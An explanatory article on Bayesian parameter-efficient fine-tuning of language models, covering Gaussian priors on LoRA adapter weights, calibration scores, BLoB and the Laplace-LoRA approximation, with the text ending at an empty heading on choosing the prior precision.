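# Bayesian parameter-efficient fine-tuning: Gaussian priors on adapter weights and the output uncertainty they produce

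## What does it mean to treat adapter weights as random?

Ordinary parameter-efficient fine-tuning adapts a large language model to a task by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights, the adapter, to one final setting. The Bayesian version puts a probability distribution over many possible settings, so uncertainty about the adapter weights carries through to the model's answers. The aim is to get reliable probabilities, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

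Treating adapter weights as random means that we are uncertain about their values, not that they fluctuate inside the machine. A few thousand training examples are not enough to determine the weights, so Bayesian methods use a distribution to describe which values remain possible and how plausible each one is.

### From weight matrices to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and update that vector through a stack of layers. Most of the trained numbers are in matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) counts six matrices per layer, with four in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and two in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.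 A matrix W₀ multiplies its input vector x to give an output h = W₀x. Non-linear operations come between the matrices.

The last matrix produces the logits, one score for each possible token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. On a question with two options, the option with the higher logit has a probability of 88% if it leads by 2, 98% if it leads by 4, and 99.995% if it leads by 10. For multiple-choice tasks, researchers usually keep only the logits of the answer letters, and most experiments on Bayesian adapters do this.

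### LoRA and bottleneck adapters

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of one task. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each task needs its own copy of the model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues put that copy at 350 gigabytes. Their remedy, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes W₀ and trains a correction beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, where the rank r is small, and B expands them back to full size. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 together, which is 256 times fewer. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially matches the pretrained one exactly. A constant, α/r, scales the correction. After training, an engineer can add the scaled correction to W₀ and run the merged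 model as fast as the original. This advantage is partly lost when there are many candidate adapters instead of one.

A whole model needs many such pairs. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied rank-8 LoRA to some of the matrices of Llama 2 7B. This gave them roughly 6 million weights to train, compared with the model's 7 billion.

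In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, published two years before LoRA, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small extra layers called bottleneck modules into the transformer. Each module projects a vector down to a few dimensions, applies a non-linearity, projects it back up and adds the result to the original vector. Below, "adapter" means either design, and θ stands for all the trainable weights of an adapter.

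### From one adapter to a distribution over adapters

With the pretrained weights frozen, a model with adapter weights θ assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to each answer y to a question x. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the product of the probabilities of the correct answers across the fine-tuning set D. Ordinary fine-tuning searches for the θ that maximizes the likelihood, which gives a maximum likelihood (MLE) adapter.

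The prior, p(θ), is the distribution that the researcher assumes for the adapter weights before seeing the fine-tuning data. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) adapter is the θ that maximises the likelihood times the prior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) note in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that, with a Gaussian prior, finding this θ amounts to ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Published work sometimes uses the MAP label loosely. For example, the runs that Yang and colleagues call MAP used a weight decay of zero, which makes them maximum likelihood (MLE) adapters.

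MLE and MAP training both end with a single θ. Full Bayesian inference keeps the whole distribution that Bayes' rule gives, the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Adapters that fit the data and were plausible beforehand get a high posterior density. To answer a new question, the Bayesian recipe averages the predictions of all possible adapters, each weighted by its density:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

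This average is the predictive distribution, which Blundell and colleagues describe as an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Suppose the probability of an answer is 99%, 70% and 35% under three adapters drawn from the posterior. The average is 68%. An MLE adapter that resembled the first draw would have given 99%, with no sign that other adapters fit the training data comparably well.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly. The posterior depends on p(D), which is itself an integral of likelihood times prior over every possible θ. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the product of likelihood and prior keeps a Gaussian shape, so the integral can be solved with algebra. In a transformer, θ enters through the product BA and then passes through attention, activation functions and softmax, layer after layer. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) names these non-linearities as the reason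 exact inference fails. Brute force is also infeasible, since trying just two values for each of 6 million weights would take 2 to the power of 6 million runs. Even with the exact posterior, the predictive integral would remain difficult because it contains the same network.

Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, and many of them replace the integral with an average over N weight samples, each of which is one full set of adapter weights drawn from that distribution:

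p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, θₙ)

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of such methods, use N = 10.

### Uncertain weights and random answers

If the predictive distribution gives 50% to each of two answers, every weight sample may give 50% to each, or half the samples may give 99% to one answer and half may give 99% to the other. These two cases call for different responses, even though their averages are the same.

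When all the samples give the same even split, the randomness lies in the answers themselves and is called aleatoric uncertainty. Human labels are a common source. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that labelers make mistakes and that some tasks are inherently ambiguous. *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) traces aleatoric uncertainty to hidden variables and measurement errors, which more data of the same kind will not remove. When the samples give conflicting predictions, the uncertainty is epistemic: the data have not determined the weights, and more data would help. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained vision models on increasingly large subsets of their data and found that epistemic uncertainty fell while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly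 constant.

A Bayesian adapter captures only part of a language model's epistemic uncertainty, because it treats the adapter weights θ as unknown but the frozen weights W₀ as known. If pretraining introduced an error that the fine-tuning data don't cover, all the weight samples may produce the same wrong answer.

### Scoring probabilities: ECE and NLL

Accuracy counts right answers and ignores confidence, so researchers need other scores for the probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration through frequencies: of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the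 predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the mean of −ln p(correct answer), and is also the loss that fine-tuning minimises on the training data. Lower is better for both scores.

A model might answer ten two-option questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and get three right in each group. The 60% bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy. The 90% bin has a gap of 30 points and holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 15%. At 90% confidence, the NLL is 0.11 for a correct answer and 2.30 for a wrong one. At 60%, the values are 0.51 and 0.92. The mean NLL over all ten answers is 0.83, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing at random and always stating 50% confidence, even though the model is right six times in ten. If the model stated 99% confidence instead of 90% on the first five answers, the ECE would rise to 19.5%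 and the NLL to 1.26, because the logarithm gives confident errors a large penalty.

The coin-flipper also shows why ECE alone misleads. It states 50% confidence and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero, though its answers are no better than chance. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection and adds that ECE is a biased estimate of true miscalibration, that the bias can differ from model to model, and that the score considers only the top answer. NLL does not reward empty caution in the same way, because only the true probabilities minimise it in expectation. But it mixes accuracy and calibration into one number, so most papers report accuracy, ECE and NLL together.

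### Why small fine-tuning sets produce overconfidence

Guo and colleagues suggest how a model can become overconfident. Once it gets nearly all its training answers right, it can still lower the training loss by widening the lead of the correct logit. On a two-option question, the loss is 0.13 when the lead is 2 and 0.00005 when it is 10, so training continues to widen the lead. If the wrong option leads by 10 on a new question, the loss is 10. In their experiments with image classifiers, ECE was higher in larger networks and lower with stronger weight decay, though they don't claim these relationships are causal.

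An adapter trained on a small dataset can easily become overconfident. Yang and colleagues tested one with roughly 6 million weights on ARC-Challenge, a science quiz with about 1,100 training questions. After 5,000 steps of four questions each, it had been trained on every question about 18 times. The model then answered 66.3% of the test questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 31.0%. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 3.28, worse than the 1.39 from guessing uniformly among four options. On the small version of Winogrande, a two-option test of common sense, accuracy was 67.4%, ECE was 31.2% and NLL was 3.15, compared with 0.69 for guessing. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin used to compute the ECE, its average confidence on Winogrande was close to 99%.

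Those figures come from a 2023 model, but the effect also appears in the newer Qwen3 family. Samplawski and colleagues report that MLE fine-tuning on the same small Winogrande set raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but worsened the NLL from 1.66 to 2.61. The NLL does not worsen on every task. When they fine-tuned on a puzzle about logic circuits, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 84.2% and the NLL fell from 2.01 to 0.29. The change in NLL probably depends on how much better the adapter fits its training answers than unseen ones.

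Scarce data cannot fully explain overconfidence in language models, either. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base models with versions their developers had instruction-tuned on a large scale. For Qwen3 4B, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, but ECE also rose, from 4% to 24%. They cite research that attributes overconfidence to reward models, the scoring systems used in such training, favouring confident responses whether or not they are correct. A posterior over adapter weights is meant to capture uncertainty from limited data, so there is no strong reason to expect it to correct a bias in the training signal.

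### Why only the adapter

Yang and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference has more to offer at fine-tuning than at pretraining. Fine-tuning data are scarce compared with the vast data used in pretraining, and base models are already reasonably well calibrated after pretraining. Fine-tuning also takes so much less computation than pretraining that it leaves room for extra computation. This argument implies that the benefit should shrink as the fine-tuning set grows. Samplawski and colleagues found this on Winogrande, where Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods converged with more training examples.

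A Gaussian over all 7 billion weights of Llama 2 7B that includes every correlation between them needs a 7-billion-by-7-billion covariance matrix. For 6 million adapter weights, the matrix is more than a million times smaller, with 3.6 × 10¹³ entries. It would still take up 144 terabytes at four bytes per entry, so methods for adapters have to simplify the Gaussian further. The crudest simplification keeps one variance per weight and ignores correlations, which adds only 6 million numbers.

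### The baselines

Besides MLE and MAP adapters, three older techniques are common baselines. A deep ensemble trains several adapters independently from different random seeds and averages their probabilities at test time.

Samplawski and colleagues train ten adapters for a deep ensemble, which requires ten times as much training and storage as a single adapter. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one adapter. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units during training, 10% in their setup. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time and averages the predictions from several passes, each with different units switched off. Ashukha and colleagues show that both techniques fit the formula for the predictive distribution, with a different distribution over weights in place of the posterior. A deep ensemble, for instance, puts equal probability on a few separate settings of the weights.

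Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, chosen to minimise the NLL on held-out examples, and leaves the weights unchanged. With T = 2, a lead of 4 becomes a lead of 2, and 98% confidence drops to 88%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The method takes little compute, and Ashukha and colleagues want it applied to every method before anyone compares log-likelihoods, since in their image-classification tests the ranking of methods could depend on the temperature. Because the same T applies to every question, it can correct a model's overall confidence but gives no information about which questions the fine-tuning data left open.

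## What does a Gaussian prior on adapter weights assume?

Some of the uncertainty that a Bayesian adapter expresses comes from its prior and not from the fine-tuning data. With a thousand training examples and millions of weights, this share is large. The usual choice is the isotropic Gaussian, which gives every entry of A and B an independent normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance:

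p(θ) = N(0, I/λ)

Here λ is the precision, the inverse of the variance, so each weight has a prior standard deviation σ = 1/√λ. Yang and colleagues use this prior and choose λ based on the model evidence, p(D) in Bayes' rule.

Setting A and B to zero leaves W₀ unchanged, so the centre of this prior is the pretrained model. For a network trained from scratch, a zero-mean prior is centred on a network whose weights are all zero, which computes nothing useful.

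### Weight decay as a prior

The logarithm of Bayes' rule shows why a Gaussian prior amounts to weight decay:

log p(θ | D) = log p(D | θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖² + constant

The prior's term has gradient −λθ, so it shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step of gradient descent. Training code normally averages the loss over the n examples, which also divides the prior's term by n. For *BayesAdapter*, a method that fine-tunes whole networks rather than adapters, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the resulting weight-decay coefficient as 1/(σ²n).

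The formula also gives the prior implied by a weight-decay setting. Wang and colleagues train their MAP baseline with a weight decay of 0.00001. With 1,000 examples, that corresponds to σ = 10. The match is only approximate for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients, but a prior this wide hardly restricts the adapter.

### What the prior implies for the weight change

A and B affect the model only through their product, ΔW = BA, so the assumption that matters is the one about ΔW. Each of its entries is a sum of r products:

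ΔWᵢⱼ = Σₖ Bᵢₖ Aₖⱼ

If the entries of A have variance σA² and those of B have variance σB², each product has mean zero and variance σA²σB², so the sum of the r products has mean zero and variance r·σA²·σB².

Because ΔW is the product of two factors, its size is very sensitive to σ. *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation* (2025), which adapts the speech recogniser Whisper, uses σ = 0.01 for both factors at rank 32, which gives each entry of ΔW a standard deviation of about 0.0006. With σ = 0.1 it would be 0.06, a hundred times larger. If the pretrained weights had a typical size of 0.02, a typical change would be about 3% of that size under the first prior and almost three times that size under the second. LoRA multiplies these standard deviations by α/r, so at fixed α they shrink as 1/√r when the rank grows.

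Any two entries of ΔW are uncorrelated, because the signs of the factors are independent and cancel on average, but the entries are not all independent. Entries in row i share the row Bᵢ, so if one is large in magnitude, the others are more likely to be large too. The correlation between their squares is 1/(r + 3), or about 0.09 at rank 8. Entries in the same column are linked in the same way through A. ΔW also has rank at most r, which no distribution with independent entries could guarantee.

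The entries of ΔW also have heavier tails than a Gaussian. For a fixed row Bᵢ, the entry ΔWᵢⱼ is Gaussian with variance σA²‖Bᵢ‖². Since ‖Bᵢ‖² is random, the overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Its fourth moment is 3σA⁴σB⁴(r² + 2r), and dividing by the squared variance gives a kurtosis of 3 + 6/r. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so the excess is 6/r, or 0.75 at rank 8. At that rank, an entry falls more than four standard deviations from zero about once in 1,300 draws, compared with once in 15,800 for a Gaussian.

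The prior also affects which update MAP estimation selects. A Gaussian placed directly on the entries of ΔW would penalise the sum of its squared singular values, which measure the strength of the matrix's separate directions. Weight decay on the factors A and B instead controls only an upper bound on the size of BA, as *GPart* (2026) points out. The smallest value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) among all pairs with the same product is the sum of that product's singular values, called the nuclear norm. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) therefore restates weight decay on LoRA as a nuclear-norm penalty with a limit on the rank, and *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) proves that the two penalties share their local minima.

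The difference matters when an update could be concentrated in one singular value or spread over several. An update with one nonzero singular value of 5 has the same sum of squares, 25, as an update with singular values of 3 and 4. Their nuclear norms are 5 and 7, so weight decay on A and B favours the first. A MAP adapter therefore tends towards a rank lower than r. This holds for the peak of the posterior, but an average over the whole posterior also depends on how much volume surrounds each solution.

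### Many pairs of factors, one model

For every invertible r × r matrix R, the pair (BR, R⁻¹A) has the same product as (B, A), because R and R⁻¹ cancel. The model therefore produces the same output for every input with either adapter. At rank 8, R has 64 free entries, so each adapted matrix has 64 directions in which the adapter weights can move without changing the model's output.

All these pairs have the same likelihood, but they usually differ in prior density. Suppose ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² are both 1. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 raises the sum of squares from 2 to 100.01, which lowers the prior density even though the model is unchanged. Only rotations and reflections preserve the density for every A and B. At rank 8, they account for 28 of the 64 directions, and the posterior is flat along those 28. In the other 36 directions, only the prior limits the weights.

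This redundancy does no harm to the exact predictive distribution, since equivalent adapters make the same predictions. It causes errors when a Gaussian around one trained solution replaces the exact posterior. In the simplest case, a and b are single numbers whose product should be 1. The equivalent solutions form the curve ab = 1, but a Gaussian spreads along straight lines. The tangent to the curve at a = b = 1 passes through the points (1 + t, 1 − t), where the product is 1 − t². The product is still 0.99 at t = 0.1 but falls to zero at t = 1.

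*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for neural networks in general. In directions where the training data give no curvature, the Gaussian keeps the full variance of the prior, so weight samples leave the curve of equivalent solutions and no longer fit the training data. Linearisation avoids this by replacing the model with its first-order expansion. In the example, the linearised product is 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1), which stays at 1 along the line. Sampled weights fitted better when Roy and colleagues added training data, which leaves fewer directions without curvature. The thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) develops a posterior that follows the curves. In its comparison, the plain Gaussian was the only method that underfitted.

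For adapters, symmetry accounts for only a small part of the unconstrained directions. ARC-Challenge has about 1,100 training questions with four answer logits each, so to first order the data can constrain at most about 4,400 directions among roughly 6 million adapter weights. The prior sets the variance in all the others. Moving the weights in these directions has no first-order effect on the training answers, but it can change answers to new questions. The uncertainty about a new question therefore depends heavily on σ.

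In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) point out that the set of equivalent solutions changes dimension when the rank of BA drops, and that the quadratic approximation a Gaussian relies on breaks down there. They treat a single adapted layer in a linearised network. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, which has 65,536 adapter weights, their formula gives an effective count of 65,472 if the correct update has rank 8, or 64 fewer than the actual count. If the correct update is zero, the effective count is 32,752, about half. These are limits for very large datasets, so they don't directly describe fine-tuning on a thousand examples.

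Breaking the symmetry can also help lower an adapter's rank. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian posterior with one noise level for each of the r components of BA. It proves that, when the noise levels all differ, the only changes R that keep the posterior in this form are reorderings and sign flips of the components. Training must therefore settle on particular components. In tests on two tasks, ordering the components by noise recovered the main directions of the update much faster than random orderings did, so noisy components could be removed to lower the rank.

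### Why BLoB makes only A random

LoRA training starts from B = 0. If B also had some variance at the start, the average output would still match the pretrained model's, but each weight sample would shift the output away from that match. Wang and colleagues argue that training would fluctuate strongly and need an impractical number of samples. In BLoB they therefore give only A a distribution and treat B as an ordinary trained matrix, which also halves the extra memory.

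They acknowledge that B could instead start with almost no variance. The Whisper adapter does this, giving the entries of B an initial standard deviation of e⁻⁵⁰. The argument against a random B is therefore about the start of training, not what the posterior should contain. Other methods make different parts random. ScalaBL, as described in *BaRA* (2026), inserts a small scaling matrix between B and A and makes only that matrix random. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both factors random but generates them from smaller random matrices, using a sparse Gaussian process in place of the isotropic prior.

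Keeping B fixed makes the distribution of the full weight matrix W = W₀ + BA easy to work out. Suppose each entry of A is an independent Gaussian with mean Mₖⱼ and standard deviation Ωₖⱼ. Column j of W is then a fixed vector plus B times column j of A, so it is Gaussian with covariance B diag(Ωⱼ²) Bᵀ. Different columns are independent. BLoB's first theorem collects the columns into one long vector, which has mean W₀ + BM and covariance

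Σ = [I ⊗ B] diag(Ω²) [I ⊗ Bᵀ]

where I ⊗ B is a large matrix with a copy of B for each column of W. In contrast to the case where both factors are random, W is exactly Gaussian here, and entries in the same column are generally correlated.

This Gaussian is degenerate, meaning that it has no variance in most directions. A 4096 by 4096 matrix W has 16.8 million entries, but with a rank-8 adapter it can vary in at most 32,768 directions, or 0.2% of the total. The posterior has no uncertainty about W in the other directions.

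The second theorem concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Variational training, the approach BLoB takes, penalises the divergence of the posterior from the prior. Computing it over 16.8 million weights would be expensive, so Wang and colleagues choose a prior for W with the same low-rank shape as the posterior. It has mean W₀ and covariance σp²(I ⊗ BBᵀ), and with it

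KL[q(W) ‖ p(W)] = KL[q(A) ‖ p(A)]

where p(A) gives every entry of A mean zero and standard deviation σp. The equality holds because both distributions of W come from distributions of A through the same map, A → W₀ + BA. If the columns of B are linearly independent, the map loses no information and the divergence stays the same. At the very first step B is zero, so this condition fails, but it can hold once B has moved.

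### A prior that changes during training

The prior in the second theorem depends on B, which is learned from the fine-tuning data. The distribution it places on W therefore changes at every training step, although a prior should describe beliefs held before seeing the data.

The method is coherent if we treat B as an unknown constant of the model, which training estimates while the prior on A stays fixed. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. But the posterior then leaves out all uncertainty about B, which holds half of the adapter's weights when W₀ is square.

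Training B freely also makes σp matter less. A prior with σp = 0.1 and some matrix B gives the same distribution over W as a prior with σp = 1 and the matrix B/10. The KL term doesn't penalize B, so training can compensate for any change in σp by rescaling B, and the best achievable objective is the same for every σp. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that σp controls a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. That effect probably comes from the training process, which starts at B = 0 and stops after 5,000 steps. If so, σp acts more like a training setting than an assumption about which weight changes are plausible.

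### Do the problems of Bayesian transformers carry over?

Earlier results with Gaussian priors in transformers were discouraging. In *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) trained small transformers with distributions over their weights and tested them on two synthetic datasets, part-of-speech tagging and handwritten digit recognition. On tagging, ordinary training reached 97.1% accuracy, a Gaussian variational posterior 87.1% and a linearised Laplace approximation 95.9%. On the digits, the variational model reached 10.1%, which is chance level, compared with 97.9% for ordinary training. Calibration was also worse. Changing the form of the posterior made little difference.

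Cinquin and colleagues found that no single family of distributions matched the trained weights across datasets. Priors adjusted to the observed weights improved the likelihood in nearly all cases, by up to 33% on the digits but by only about 2% or less on word labelling, and the models still performed worse than those trained in the ordinary way. Priors that look neutral on weights can also imply strong assumptions about outputs. When the researchers drew networks from the original priors, the entropy of their predictions for the digits ranged from about 1 to 2.3, where 2.3 corresponds to equal probabilities for all ten digits. Some untrained networks were therefore fairly confident in arbitrary answers.

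A draw from a narrow adapter prior is the pretrained model with a small disturbance, whereas a draw from a prior over all the weights is a random transformer. Cinquin and colleagues object that an earlier method was not strictly Bayesian because it set its prior from already fitted weights. This objection is weaker for fine-tuning, where the prior is centred on a model trained on separate data. But a wide adapter prior may not keep draws close to that model. With σ = 0.1 at rank 32, the disturbance may be larger than the pretrained weights, and draws could give answers as arbitrary as a random transformer's.

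Later results also suggest that the training method was part of the problem. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), Shen, Daheim and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch with IVON, a variational optimiser that matched or beat the standard optimiser, Adam. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports better accuracy and calibration from applying IVON to LoRA. But variational methods can still perform poorly on adapters. On the small Winogrande set, Wang and colleagues measured 69.0% accuracy for ordinary LoRA and 56.5% for an older variational method applied to A, with large differences between runs. BLoB reached 69.1% and reduced the ECE from 29.8% to 9.4%.

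The general failure found in 2021 therefore does not apply to adapters, but the doubt about the prior remains, because good results with a Gaussian prior don't show that it describes plausible adapters well. A more direct test would be to repeat the 2021 checks on adapters by comparing trained values of A and B with the assumed Gaussian, and by drawing adapters from the prior to see how the model answers.

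### Priors for other kinds of adapter

In a bottleneck module, zero weights also leave the pretrained model unchanged, so a zero-mean prior is again centred on that model. The non-linearity between the two projections removes most of LoRA's symmetry. With the common choice of ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the only remaining symmetries are generally reordering the hidden units and rescaling each one by a positive factor.

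A prior can also be centred on weights that already solve the task. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each class. Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2024) adapt CLIP from a few examples per class in a different *BayesAdapter*, which trains one weight vector per class on top of the frozen image features. Their Gaussian prior centres each vector on CLIP's embedding of the class description, so the prior mean is CLIP's own classifier. They prove that an existing adapter, CLAP, is the MAP estimate under this prior. Averaged over 11 datasets with one image encoder, replacing that single estimate with a Gaussian posterior lowered ECE from 6.6% to 4.2% and accuracy from 70.2% to 69.5%. The adapter does not multiply factors together, so the symmetry problem does not arise, and its logits are exactly Gaussian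 when its weights are.

*AdaPTS* (Benechehab, Feofanov et al., 2025) adds an adapter to frozen forecasting models that handle one time series at a time. The adapter transforms several related series into new ones, passes each through the model and converts the forecasts back. One version uses dropout as approximate inference over the adapter's weights. Another instead places a standard Gaussian prior, N(0, I), on the transformed series, which are the frozen model's inputs, and the adapter's weights keep single values.

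## How does the Laplace approximation find a posterior for a trained adapter?

The Laplace approximation builds a Gaussian posterior around an adapter after ordinary training. The trained weights become the mean, and the variances depend on how quickly the posterior density falls as the weights move away from their trained values. Where it falls steeply, few other values are plausible, so the variance is small. Yang and colleagues applied this idea to LoRA and called the method Laplace-LoRA.

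### An example with one weight

Suppose an adapter has a single weight θ, which is the lead of option A's logit over option B's on every question. A is the right answer to eight of the ten training questions. The model gives A the probability s = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and with a prior precision of λ = 1 the log-posterior is, up to a constant,

8 ln s + 2 ln(1 − s) − θ²/2

The log posterior peaks at θ = 0.90, where A has a probability of 71%. Maximum likelihood would give θ = 1.39 and a probability of 80%, so the prior has pulled the estimate towards zero. At the peak, the second derivative is −(10·s(1 − s) + 1) = −3.06. A Gaussian's log-density has a second derivative of −1/variance, so the Gaussian with the same curvature has variance 1/3.06 = 0.33 and standard deviation 0.57. Its central 95% covers probabilities of A from 44% to 88%. If A were right on 80 of 100 questions instead, the standard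 deviation would be 0.24.

The method uses only the position of the peak and the curvature there. It misses skewness, long tails and any other peaks.

### Curvature for a whole adapter

With P weights instead of one, the second derivative becomes a P × P matrix. A second-order expansion around the trained weights θ̂ gives

log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ̂ | D) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H = −∇² log p(D | θ̂) + λI

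and the approximate posterior is N(θ̂, H⁻¹). The expansion has no linear term because the slope at a peak is zero.

In a neural network, the exact second derivatives of the log-likelihood can have the wrong sign in some directions, and inverting H could then produce negative variances. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the Fisher information F, which is never negative in any direction:

F = Σₙ E[ ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ̂) ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ̂)ᵀ ]

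Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

The sum runs over the training questions. The expectation is over answers y drawn from the model's own probabilities, so the correct answers affect F only through the trained weights. In the one-weight example, the gradient is 1 − s for answer A and −s for answer B. Its expected square is s(1 − s), so F is 10·s(1 − s), the same as the exact curvature.

Yang and colleagues' printed formulas have the wrong signs in the expansion and the covariance, and they omit the logarithm from F. Their algorithm for choosing λ omits the inverse in Σ and adds λ‖θ̂‖² instead of subtracting half of it. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes the logarithm in F. That paper uses the same kind of curvature at a fixed checkpoint, without training adapters.

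Because of the factor s(1 − s), a question contributes 0.25 to F when the model is undecided, 0.16 at 80% confidence and only 0.0001 at 99.99%. If an overconfident adapter is almost certain of all its training answers, the curvature can therefore be very small, so the prior determines most of the posterior variance.

### Splitting the curvature by layer

For 6 million adapter weights, F would take up the same 144 terabytes as a full covariance matrix. Yang and colleagues therefore use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which makes two simplifications.

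KFAC first ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block of F per layer. Yang and colleagues count A and B as separate layers, so the posterior has no correlations between them. In the earlier toy adapter, for example, the product of two numbers a and b should be 1. Near a = b = 1, the data constrain the sum a + b but not the difference a − b. Without the cross term, the Gaussian constrains a and b separately. If the prior is weak, this makes the variance of the sum twice as large as it should be and the variance of the difference far too small.

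The second simplification applies within each block. Suppose a layer receives an input vector a, and g is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the layer's weight matrix is then gaᵀ, and the block for that layer is

Fₗ = Σₙ E[ (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ) ]

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. KFAC replaces this sum of products with a product of sums:

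Fₗ ≈ (1/N) (Σₙ aaᵀ) ⊗ (Σₙ E[ggᵀ])

where N is the number of training examples. The replacement would be exact if the inputs and the gradients varied independently of each other.

At rank 8, the block of F for the matrix A has about 1.07 billion entries. Its input factor is 4096 × 4096 and its gradient factor is 8 × 8, so together they have about 64 times fewer entries. For B, the input factor is 8 × 8 and the gradient factor is 4096 × 4096. In both cases, one factor is as large as W₀, the frozen matrix that LoRA avoids training. Yang and colleagues adapt two attention matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. Those matrices alone would need 128 large factors, or about 8.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

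*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) avoids the large factor by placing a small r × r matrix between the two LoRA matrices and applying the Laplace approximation to that matrix. At rank 8, the small matrix has only 64 weights, so its full curvature matrix has 4,096 entries.

### Compressing the large factor

Laplace-LoRA instead stores each large factor as KKᵀ, where K is a thin matrix with 4,096 rows and 10 columns. K has 40,960 entries, about 410 times fewer than the full factor. Computing the full factor first and compressing it afterwards would defeat the purpose, so Yang and colleagues build K incrementally:

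1. Start with K filled with zeros.
2. Take the next vector, which is an input a for the matrix A or a gradient g for the matrix B, and attach it to K as an eleventh column.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of this 4096 × 11 matrix, which separates it into perpendicular directions ordered by strength.
4. Keep the ten strongest directions, scaled by their strengths, as the new K, and return to step 2.

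Each round discards the weakest direction. This can only reduce the estimated curvature, so for a given λ the compressed posterior is at least as wide as the one from uncompressed KFAC.

The remaining calculations also avoid large matrices. If LLᵀ is the small 8 × 8 factor, the inverse covariance of one block is

Σ⁻¹ = λI + (L ⊗ K)(L ⊗ K)ᵀ

The second term has rank at most 8 × 10 = 80. (The paper's appendix gives 40, based on a LoRA rank of 4, but its experiments use rank 8.) Two standard identities reduce the work to an 80 × 80 matrix:

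M = I + (1/λ)(LᵀL ⊗ KᵀK)

Choosing λ requires the determinant of Σ⁻¹, which the matrix determinant lemma provides. For a block with P weights,

log det Σ⁻¹ = P log λ + log det M

Prediction requires Σ itself, which follows from the Woodbury identity:

Σ = (1/λ)I − (1/λ²)(L ⊗ K) M⁻¹ (L ⊗ K)ᵀ

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. To predict, Yang and colleagues linearise the model in its adapter weights, which makes the logits Gaussian. If gᵢ is the gradient of logit i with respect to the weights, the covariance of logits i and j is gᵢᵀΣgⱼ, summed over the blocks. When the gradients for a new question are orthogonal to the stored directions, the logits keep their full prior variance. Computing these gradients requires a backward pass through the model for each new question, which *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language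 Models* (2025) lists as a limitation.

### Choosing λ from the training data

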